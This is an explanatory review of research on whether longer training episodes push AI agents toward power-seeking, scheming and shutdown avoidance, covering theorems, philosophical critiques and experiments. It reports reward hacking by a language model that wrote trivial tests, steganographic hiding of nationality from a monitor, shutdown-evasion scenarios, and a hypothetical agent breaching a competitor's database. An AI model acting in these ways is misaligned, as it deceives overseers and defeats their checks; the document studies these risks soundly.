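This reassurance depends on the agent not caring about anything after the month ends. Carlsmith expects this mainly because training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about what happens after the episode, and penalises a model that gives up reward within the episode for the sake of something later. No training process on Earth, for example, can directly teach a model to care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion. This reasoning applies as much to month-long episodes as to five-minute ones.

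A model with a beyond-episode goal may seek high reward in training because it expects this to help it achieve that goal later. Such a model gives up no reward during the episode, so the penalty does not apply to it.

Carlsmith still thinks that long episodes are at least somewhat more likely to produce beyond-episode goals. A model trained on month-long tasks practises reasoning about distant consequences and gets better at predicting them. If scheming requires a set of such habits as well as a long-term goal, long episodes will already have taught the model many of them. He adds, more speculatively, that such a model may think more often about things beyond the episode and could then develop goals about them.

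He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model that has learned to care about a whole month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one that cares about five minutes. He can't find a good justification for this. One possibility is that training favours simpler goals, but he doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month".

These are reasons to expect a difference, but they are not measurements. Carlsmith also assumes that all the models he compares already pursue goals and understand their situation. If longer episodes make models more likely to develop those traits, the effect of length could be greater than his comparison suggests.

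Short episodes don't necessarily prevent long-term goals either. Running many year-long episodes would take too long, so developers may instead reward decisions that seem likely to have good results later. Carlsmith notes that in that case, how far ahead the model learns to look depends on the developers' judgements rather than the episode's length. If they reward decisions for their expected effect in three years, training on one-hour episodes could produce a goal that spans three years.

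These judgements are also less precise than real results. Developers may be able to tell that a decision will probably help the company over three years, but not whether it will harm other people along the way. Carlsmith thinks this makes it easier to give a model the wrong long-term goal by accident. The model may instead learn only to impress its assessors. Its goal then stays within the episode, but the training has failed to make it care about long-term profit.

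For long-term work, both long and short episodes carry a risk. Long episodes give the agent time to benefit from power within the episode, while short ones that reward expected long-term results may teach it to care about what happens afterwards.

### Leakage between episodes

An agent can also come to act for the benefit of later episodes without being given a goal that extends that far. Carlsmith's game in which each day's agent can pass points to the next day's agent is a version of a test in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The paper examines which changes to a learning algorithm make it respond to incentives that are present in its environment but that it normally doesn't respond to.

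In the test, an agent chooses at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point immediately and raises it by a full point on the next step. An agent that always cooperates therefore scores half a point more per step than one that always defects. The experimenters set the discount factor to 0, so each step works like a separate episode and the agent should always defect. Agents that learned by a simple policy-gradient method almost always defected.

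The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although their learning rule still gave no weight to the next step. Shortening the interval between replacements made the problem worse by making cooperation more common, because selection had more chances to shape the population.

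Krueger and colleagues suggested two explanations and tested each with a different algorithm. One is that the outer selection process optimises over a longer period than the agent does. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer process that maximised total reward over the last T steps, and cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

The other explanation is correlation, as in the game. An agent that is cooperating now has probably just cooperated, so cooperation looks better than it is. This can happen without any outer process, and Q-learning kept cooperating in three of five runs.

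As a remedy, the experimenters tried *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner cooperates, another learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours cooperation. In most cases, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, but with ten learners and replacements after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

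Context swapping may help less if all the learners are copies of one model. Each copy would then move into an environment left by another copy that behaves the same way, so a model that cooperates would usually enter an environment where another copy had just cooperated.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that could improve its accuracy by changing its users' interests or driving some users away. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate more quickly, but the users also changed faster and their interests changed more overall. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, this extra influence on users appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that the problem may not be visible in weak systems. Context swapping did not work well here. The experimenters built the simulation so that recommendations would change users. It therefore shows what selection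 can do when a recommender has the opportunity to influence its users, but not how often real recommenders have that opportunity.

These experiments all used simple learners and short steps rather than month-long tasks. The shop's agent could affect the next month through the accounts, stock and notes it leaves behind. Persistent memory alone doesn't give an agent an incentive to prepare for later episodes. BoMAI, for example, remembers all its past episodes but plans only for the current one. The incentive arises if developers train or select agents using results that earlier episodes influenced.

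Suppose an agent can spend the last week of an episode acquiring computing power, which costs seven days' profit but raises daily profit by 30% throughout the next episode. If episodes last 30 days, the next one gains nine days' profit, for a net gain of two days' profit over both episodes. If episodes last ten days, the next one gains only three days' profit, for a net loss of four. Developers who select agents on their combined profit over two episodes would therefore favour agents that acquire computing power only if episodes last 30 days. But if the computing power lasts all year and developers select agents on the whole year's profit, dividing the year into shorter episodes does little to remove the incentive to acquire it.

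## The view that the theorems do not predict trained systems

The shop's agent and Turner's agents plan perfectly for a single goal, which is either given or drawn at random. A trained system has whatever goals its training produced, possibly several, and it makes mistakes. Some philosophers therefore doubt that theorems about power-seeking predict what such a system will do, however long its episodes last.

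### Wanting power and wanting it at any price

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about AI risk tend to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

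Thorstad argues that to predict a takeover, one must show both that AI systems would find power useful and that they would care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this point and compare AI systems to states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor.

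Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire power with very little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's goals.

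Neither philosopher discusses the length of an episode, but it affects both arguments. Gallow's point about time weakens as the horizon grows, because the agent has longer to use what it acquires, but the point still holds for some goals. In one of his examples, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Any time it spends gathering resources delays the delivery, even if the deadline is later.

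Thorstad's point about competing values depends on how the agent weighs them. Suppose the shop's agent could make 2 extra points of profit a day by breaking into a competitor's customer database, and it counts the harm as a one-off loss of 50 points. It should leave the database alone in a 10-day episode, where it would gain 20 points, but break in if the episode lasts 30 days, because it would then gain 60. If it instead counts the harm as a loss of 3 points for each day it uses the data, or follows a rule against breaking in, it should leave the database alone however long the episode is.

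An agent that assigns a fixed penalty to doing harm is therefore more dangerous in long episodes. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an extreme case, *rapid swamping*, in which an agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. The paper mentions possible remedies, such as capping the agent's utility or making it averse to risk. If the agent counted at most 50 points of extra profit, it would leave the database alone at every episode length.

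Thorstad also doubts that developers will build agents with such extreme values. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about agents, because a model can describe the right action in a conversation and act differently when working for a reward. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model, often cheated in METR's tests, although that is very different from seeking power over humanity.

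### From shutdown to takeover

One of Thorstad's objections to Turner and colleagues' 2021 paper is that its theorems concern shutdown, when what matters is whether an agent would aim to disempower humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown makes an agent that already has this aim harder to stop, but doesn't give an agent the aim.

Thorstad considers two ways to get from these theorems to Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulating resources. The first is that an agent needs as many resources as possible to keep its options open. Drawing on Gallow, he replies that disempowering people could also close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The second is that the conjecture follows from the tendency to seek POWER. He replies that an agent could seek POWER to save the whales.

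Thorstad treats time only as a discount rate. A longer episode raises the reward an agent loses if it is shut down early, so it strengthens the part of the argument he is willing to grant. Whether disempowering people would bring the agent more reward still depends on its goal.

### Counting goals that nobody has

Thorstad also objects to how Turner and colleagues count rearranged reward functions, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. In his example, an agent gives shutdown a value of 3 and no other state more than 2, so it shuts down. Most rearrangements of these values would keep it active, but this matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

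Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He gives helping her a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of ways to rearrange the values so that they favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He expects an intelligent agent with reasonably good training to be similar.

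This objection applies directly to episode length, although Thorstad doesn't draw the connection. In the end-state count, the share of random goals that favour staying active rises with the length of the episode only because there are more end states to count. If we can't infer anything about an agent's values from the number of bad options, we also can't infer anything about them from the growth of that number in a longer episode.

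In Thorstad's second example, *Dreamland*, the counting argument leads to an absurd conclusion. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as any alternative, for most reward functions and at every discount factor.

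Suppose an agent cares only about the state it ends up in, and it can choose between shutdown and nine other permanent states. If the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed, shutdown is best for 10% of reward functions. If designers replace shutdown with 91 permanent states in which the agent counts sheep, one of those is best for 91% of reward functions.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would choose to count sheep, but then designers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but if it is right, the number of states doesn't determine what an agent will do.

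A longer episode makes the problem worse. If Dreamland offers three choices per step and the outside world offers two, counting end states implies that Dreamland is the better choice for 60% of goals with one step left and 98% with ten. The calculation that implies an agent will almost certainly stay active in a long episode therefore also implies that it will almost certainly choose Dreamland.

Turner's answer to the critic who added a log of actions would also work here. He wanted to give more weight to goals that real systems are likely to have. Few of those goals would distinguish one sheep-counting state from another, but many would distinguish between outcomes in the outside world, so this weighting could restore the case for staying active. The prediction would then depend on evidence about which goals training produces.

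### Biases that pull in opposite directions

Even when he assumes that an agent's goals are random, Gallow finds much less instrumental convergence than Bostrom or Omohundro did. He calls an action a convergent means if an agent choosing among n actions has a better than 1/n chance of picking it. He finds only three kinds: actions that leave the agent more choices later, actions that leave less to chance, and actions that keep the agent's desires as they are.

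Seeking power often gives an agent more choices while leaving more to chance. In an online discussion of his paper, Gallow accepted that this creates two opposing biases, because more plans start with seeking power but those plans are less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case under discussion.

He doesn't say how the balance changes with time, but a simple model shows that a longer episode can tip it either way. Suppose an agent can accept a certain outcome now or continue for T steps with two choices at each step. At every step there is a 5% chance of an accident that removes all its remaining choices and leaves it with one particular outcome. All the outcomes have independent random values between 0 and 1. The probability that continuing is better is

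(1 − q) × 2ᵀ/(2ᵀ + 1) + q/2

where q = 1 − 0.95ᵀ is the chance of an accident by step T.

| Steps in the episode | Continuing is better, no accidents | Continuing is better, 5% risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 66% |
| 5 | 97% | 86% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 54% |

The extra choices matter more in the first few steps. After that, the agent is less and less likely to get to use them, and the bias fades towards 50%. Whether a longer episode favours the route with more choices therefore depends on how well the agent can control events over that time. A more capable agent that reduced the risk of accidents would keep the bias for longer.

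### When no option gives more power

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, defends part of the idea that Thorstad and Gallow criticise. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he models an agent moving through a finite decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each possible outcome. The more lotteries an agent can choose from, the more power it has. This definition does not assume discounting or a reward at every step.

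In the simplest version of this definition, position X gives more power than position Y if X offers every lottery that Y does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose X. He assumes that its goals are equally likely to favour any outcome, that no set of goals is ruled out beforehand, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

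A stricter version requires X to extend Y's lotteries in every direction, so that the agent could make any outcome at least slightly more likely than Y allows. An agent with almost any goal will then choose X and accept some risk to get it. With some idealisation, money, energy and computing power have this effect. Two further definitions also count X as more powerful if its lotteries are over different outcomes from Y's but offer the same range and more.

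Real choices rarely fit these definitions, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can solve this. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A *shield* lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A *lever* lets it give one outcome a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12.

| Agent's goal | Expected value with the shield | Expected value with the lever |
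|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome (worth 0; the others are worth 1) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Reach one good outcome (worth 1; the others are worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to satisfy prefers the shield, while one that is hard to satisfy prefers the lever. Unless we know which kind is more common, we can't say which option an agent with unknown goals will probably choose, so neither option is simply more powerful.

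Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining *near-absolute power*, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents of the kind he studies, unless they already expected good results without it or the downsides were very large. He thinks the theory may predict relatively little in a world where many powerful actors limit one another.

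His definitions do not include time, but the length of an episode can change which of two options gives more power under them. Suppose an agent can either start writing one report a day or first spend four days setting up a system that doubles its speed, and that only the number of finished reports matters. In a six-day episode, it can finish anywhere from 0 to 6 reports if it starts at once, but only 0 to 4 if it sets up the system, so starting at once gives more power. In a ten-day episode, the ranges are 0 to 10 and 0 to 12, so setting up the system gives more power.

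Extra time can't make up for a permanent loss. If the agent also has to answer a customer who will leave after three days, setting up the system means losing that customer for good. In any episode longer than eight days, each option then offers an outcome the other doesn't, so neither ranks above the other under the simplest definition. A longer episode therefore reduces the problem of incomplete rankings for losses the agent can make up later, but not for permanent ones. More time may also give the agent a better chance of reaching near-absolute power, the case in which Tarsney expects his results to be most informative.

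Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems have random goals. They might dislike seeking power, or have values close enough to ours that their power would be harmless.

### Agents that are not optimal

Another criticism is that trained agents rarely follow optimal policies. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues left extending their theory to learned policies for future work. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli began to do this by replacing optimality with *retargetability*. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can change which kind of outcome it chooses.

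They explain the idea with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get a cherry or an apple. Suppose a player assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple in some order, and picks the outcome with the highest value. There are six ways to assign the values, and death gets the highest value in only two. In both cases, swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes the player choose to survive.

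Survival can be more common even if the player doesn't maximise anything. A player that picks among the three outcomes at random survives two thirds of the time. Another player might have a dial with six settings and go left only when the dial is at 1. Both are retargetable, whereas a player that goes left at every setting isn't.

Their main theorem makes this quantitative. Suppose each setting that leads to death has n different rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two of the settings that lead to death share any of these rearrangements. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. In Pac-Man, n is 2.

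Turner and Tadepalli apply this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple. They consider an agent whose reward depends on what is on the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible at that step if the agent has left the first room, so for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its reward will leave.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, changing the reward can make a trained agent go to other rooms only if the training algorithm can discover them. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, couldn't train agents to leave the first room, so changing the reward made no difference. If an algorithm can explore three more rooms, the agent stays when a key in the first room is worth more than a sword elsewhere, and leaves to get the sword when the designers swap the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli expect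 better training algorithms to be easier to retarget in this way, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power.

They use only one episode length, T, but their setup suggests how changing it would matter. If T is too small for the agent to reach the door, no reward can make it leave. A larger T puts more screens within reach, which can make leaving optimal for a larger share of reward functions. Whether a trained agent also behaves differently depends on whether it discovers those screens during training. Longer episodes can make that harder if reward comes only at the end.

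Retargetability answers the criticism that the theorems apply only to perfect agents, but not Thorstad's objection to counting rearrangements, because the theorem still counts settings that no designer would choose. Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that different rewards would give advanced agents different internal goals. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they have proved and needs its own argument.

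Another researcher once told Turner in an online discussion that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, since knowing the best possible arrangement of a person's neurons doesn't tell you how people actually behave. Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring the advice was a serious error that made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, and he considers the retargetability paper more likely to apply to realistic agents. In a footnote to that paper, Turner and Tadepalli point out that although reward changes a network during training, the network may not try to get reward afterwards.

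Turner's later comments don't mention episode length, but a focus on optimal policies probably becomes more misleading as plans get longer. If an agent has a 1% chance of departing from the best plan at each step and can't recover, it completes a 10-step plan 90% of the time, a 100-step plan 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step plan almost never. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes do better, so the gap between trained agents and optimal policies should narrow as the agents become more capable.

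### Goals that fit the training data

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) responds to the criticism that training doesn't produce random goals. It considers only goals consistent with what the agent did in training, which it calls the *training-compatible goal set*.

They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behavior in training fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

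Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Training has not determined the values of the states ahead, so swapping those values gives another goal that fits the training data equally well. Suppose shutdown is optimal under one goal. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent can visit repeatedly makes staying active optimal, because the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. If this works for n states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n+1) of the goals, not counting ties.

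The result depends on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list:

- The agent learns a goal, and training picks it at random from the goals that fit.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no state has a negative reward.
- The discount factor is high enough.
- The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state that it visited in training.

Unlike the other replies, this one includes the horizon explicitly. A state counts towards n only if the agent can expect more than one discounted visit to it. As γ rises, more distant states qualify, so the guaranteed share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown goes up. For example, suppose the new situation is the start of a corridor of 1,000 cells, and the agent can stop in any of them. A cell d steps away counts if γ^(d−1)/(1−γ) is more than 1.

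| Effective horizon | Cells that count | Minimum share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 8 | 89% |
| 10 steps | 22 | 96% |
| 100 steps | 459 | 99.8% |

As in Turner's small examples, most of the change happens at short horizons. These figures are minimums, so the true share could already be high at an effective horizon of two steps. The effect depends on treating shutdown as a state that gives its reward only once. In Turner's models, an agent that shuts down receives the shutdown state's reward forever. Under that rule, swapping the values of shutdown and a distant cell might not change the agent's choice.

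Thorstad's objection about rearranged values applies to the assumption that training picks a goal at random from those that fit. Training might favour simple goals, or goals close to what the designers intended, even in situations that it never covered. The assumption that an agent in a new situation cannot return to states it knows from training is also demanding. The shop's agent might face its first lawsuit on day 12 and return to ordinary work the next day.

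Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent never experienced the shutdown state in training. If developers include shutdowns in training and reward the agent for accepting them, they restrict which goals are consistent with its training, and the theorem no longer applies as it stands. Long episodes make this harder to do thoroughly. In a year, one copy of an agent can complete about 105,000 five-minute episodes but only 12 month-long ones. With month-long episodes, developers would have far fewer chances to show the agent shutdowns in different situations, such as on day 3, in the middle of a lawsuit, or just before a large payment.

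## Experiments that vary the horizon or the length of the run

Most of the results so far are calculations about agents that plan perfectly. To find out whether a longer horizon makes trained agents acquire more, experimenters have to change the horizon and see what the agents learn to do. Harris didn't test this with his mazes, because he computed the best policies and trained no agent on a task. Other experiments come closer by changing the discount factor, the number of steps over which training optimises, the length of a training episode, the amount of training or the length of a run. Most of them measure behaviour that only resembles acquisition.

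### Disabling a rival to collect more apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained pairs of agents on two simple games. In Gathering, an agent gets 1 point for each apple it collects, and apples grow back after a set time. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

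The agents learned through a form of Q-learning, in episodes of 1,000 steps and with a default discount factor of 0.99. After 40 million steps of training, they fired often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful.

Agents given a higher discount factor fired more readily, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later, when the agent can collect apples undisturbed. But when apples grew back faster than a single agent could collect them, even farsighted agents didn't learn to fire, because a rival didn't reduce the number they could collect.

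This experiment directly supports the view that looking further ahead makes power worth more, since the agents disabled a competitor to get better access to a resource. Leibo and colleagues only plot the size of the effect and don't state how much more often the farsighted agents fired.

A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests how much the incentive should change with the horizon. Suppose an agent spends 5 steps aiming, collecting nothing, and then has the apples to itself for 25 steps. With an effective horizon of 10 steps, firing is worthwhile if being alone raises its harvest by at least 75%. With a horizon of 100 steps, 23% is enough, and with 1,000 steps, 20%. Most of the change happens before the horizon reaches 100 steps, because the rival soon comes back. If firing disabled the rival permanently, increasing the horizon from 100 to 1,000 steps would matter much more.

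The extra firing may have causes other than incentives. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more in Gathering, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of aiming at a moving opponent. The discount factor affects learning as well as incentives, so it could change behaviour by making a skill easier or harder to learn.

The second game, Wolfpack, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Two wolves chase a prey, and they earn more if both are nearby when one of them catches it. Farsighted wolves hunted alone more readily, even though waiting for a partner means giving up a reward now for a bigger one later. The explanation about delayed reward covers only Gathering. Hunting alone also doesn't gain a wolf resources for later use, so the Wolfpack result provides little evidence about acquisition.

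### OpenAI Five and a 14-minute horizon

Researchers have also worked with much longer horizons in games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2. Two teams of five collect gold, buy equipment and try to destroy a structure in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or around 20,000 steps for the agent.

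*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, which gives an effective horizon of 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes of play. This high discount factor gives more weight to destroying towers and winning, and less to short-term gains such as kills and farming (collecting gold).

OpenAI Five's developers expected a longer horizon to reduce one kind of resource gathering. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the agent received reward directly for collecting resources, so even a very short-sighted agent had a reason to collect them. An experiment on instrumental incentives needs a resource that gives no reward by itself, like the beam in Gathering.

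OpenAI Five also has practical problems as a test. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which the agents bought items, so the agents didn't choose how to invest their gold. The developers modified the system more than twenty times in ten months of training, and any of those changes could explain a difference between the agents' early and late play.

### Limiting how far ahead training optimises

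Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) isolated the effect of the horizon more cleanly in *MONA*. They studied *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, and focused on hacks where an early step achieves little alone but makes a later reward possible. Acquiring power has the same structure, although the experiments didn't measure it.

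Their simplest environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode ends when a camera pointed at the hole detects a box going in, so the designers intend the agent to score once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the agent loses less than half a point on the extra steps and gains a full point for the second box. Blocking the camera therefore earns more whenever the agent has time to get both boxes into the hole.

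Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1 to 50. This limit is counted from the agent's current step, so it doesn't run out as a deadline does. A one-step agent would normally be useless at a task like this, so an overseer guides it by scoring each action for how much it seems to help with the rest of the task. The combination of short-sighted training and farsighted approval is called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

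With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more of its starting positions. When the experimenters added noise to the approval, agents with very short horizons often failed at the task. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well at some intermediate horizon without blocking the camera.

The researchers then varied the number of boxes the agent needed to block the camera, from one to three. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without learning the hack. This fits the earlier model of a detour, in which the incentive depended on the detour's length relative to the episode's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in practice developers won't know how long the shortest harmful plan is, so developers would have to set a cautious limit on how far ahead the agent looks.

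The results for intermediate horizons come from value iteration, which calculates a policy instead of having the agent discover one, so they are closer to Harris's mazes than to a test of learning. But the experimenters also trained neural networks at the shortest and longest horizons. Networks trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera, while those given one-step training behaved as intended. One-step training also removed the hack from a network that already used it every time.

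A longer horizon doesn't always lead to more reward, or to more hacking. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and gets 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and gets −91. Similarly, a short-sighted agent might make the first move of a long hack for some unrelated reason and then be close enough to the payoff to finish the hack.

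### From one step to two in language models

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks with two steps each. In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training let the reward for the code influence how the model wrote its tests, whereas MONA rewarded each step separately.

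After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on tests that the experimenters had kept back.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while finances predicted it only 70% of the time. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. MONA scored about that, and ordinary training scored higher.

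The ordinary model almost never triggered the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to hide the information in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply.

In both tasks, optimising over two steps instead of one was enough to make the agent prepare for a later reward. These results don't show whether optimising over ten or a hundred steps would lead to more of this behaviour.

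MONA's protection also depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In one version of the loan task, an unchanging copy of the model made the decision, and the summary's score depended on the result. The hidden signals came back, even though training still optimised one step at a time. This fits the view that an episode's boundary matters more than its length, because the later outcome was again affecting the earlier step's reward.

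MONA's drawback is that its agents won't learn good long-term strategies that their overseers don't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players with the help of a move that experts first took for a mistake. A one-step agent would have had little chance of learning that move, because its overseers would not have approved of it. The researchers therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and correcting reward hacks is usually enough.

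In an unsuccessful experiment described in the appendix, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was certain to value the item more highly in half of them. Both could have gained by taking turns to win at a very low price. The experimenters expected ordinary training over the whole series to teach this, and the agents did try it, sometimes revealing their limits through coded bids. But they went back to competing, which is also what agents did when they learned from one auction at a time. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents over longer episodes. The longer horizon created an incentive that the trained agents didn't end up following.

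### Training agents on longer episodes

Two further studies varied how long language-model agents worked during training. Both show side effects that an experiment on acquisition would have to deal with, though neither measured acquisition itself.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web agents on WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites, with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps per episode. Agents trained on short episodes often stopped early in later tests, even when they had much more time. Agents trained on long episodes learned more slowly and behaved more randomly, because it was harder to tell which actions had led to success. They did better on a complicated content-management site, but episode length made little difference on a simpler forum site.

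An agent's behaviour can therefore reflect the length of its training episodes more than the length of its current task. An agent trained on short tasks and then given a month-long job might not use the time to acquire anything, even if doing so would help. This would be weak evidence of how the same model would behave after training on month-long jobs.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on command-line tasks at horizons labelled 4K to 16K. Agents trained at the shortest horizon gave up too soon. Those trained at the longest were the most persistent, which helped on tasks that required recovering from errors but hurt on tasks that agents with shorter horizons could already do.

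On a web-scraping task, agents from the longest setting often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the program while trying to fix it. On a text-editing task, they succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts and took 23 rounds on average, compared with 5 of 8 attempts and 13 rounds for agents from the 8K setting. With so few attempts, a difference in success this large would often arise by chance. Agents also persisted longer across the full set of tasks, where 81% of successful runs at 16K finished within 20 rounds, compared with 89% at 8K.

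These agents often lowered their chance of success by carrying on, unlike the broom with its cauldron, which raised its chance. If a similar agent kept adding servers after finishing its work, an observer could mistake a habit of carrying on for a desire for more computing power.

### More reinforcement learning on short tasks

Another approach is to keep episodes short and test whether more reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek power. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) did this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, using InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and deceiving people. He et al. (2025) introduced InstrumentalEval to test whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Comparing finished models can't show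 how such behaviour develops, so Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive stages of its training.

The model was trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as maths and programming. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed the behaviour in question.

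| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25% | 16–36% |
| After pairs of answers | 38% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 12% | 5–20% |

The share of instrumental responses rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting level. Between the first stage and the final model, 13 scenarios changed from an instrumental response to a harmless one, and only 3 changed the other way. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The share also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 36% to 22%, but the study tested only that model's first and last stages.

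The peak is less certain than the final decline. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's responses but on only 55% of responses from step 200, which is not much better than chance. Alparslan and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the exact percentages.

Many of the scenarios also push the model towards the behaviour under test. In one, an AI system organising a climate conference is asked how it would deal with sceptical guests, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". In a statistical check, differences in how the scenarios were framed didn't explain the overall pattern.

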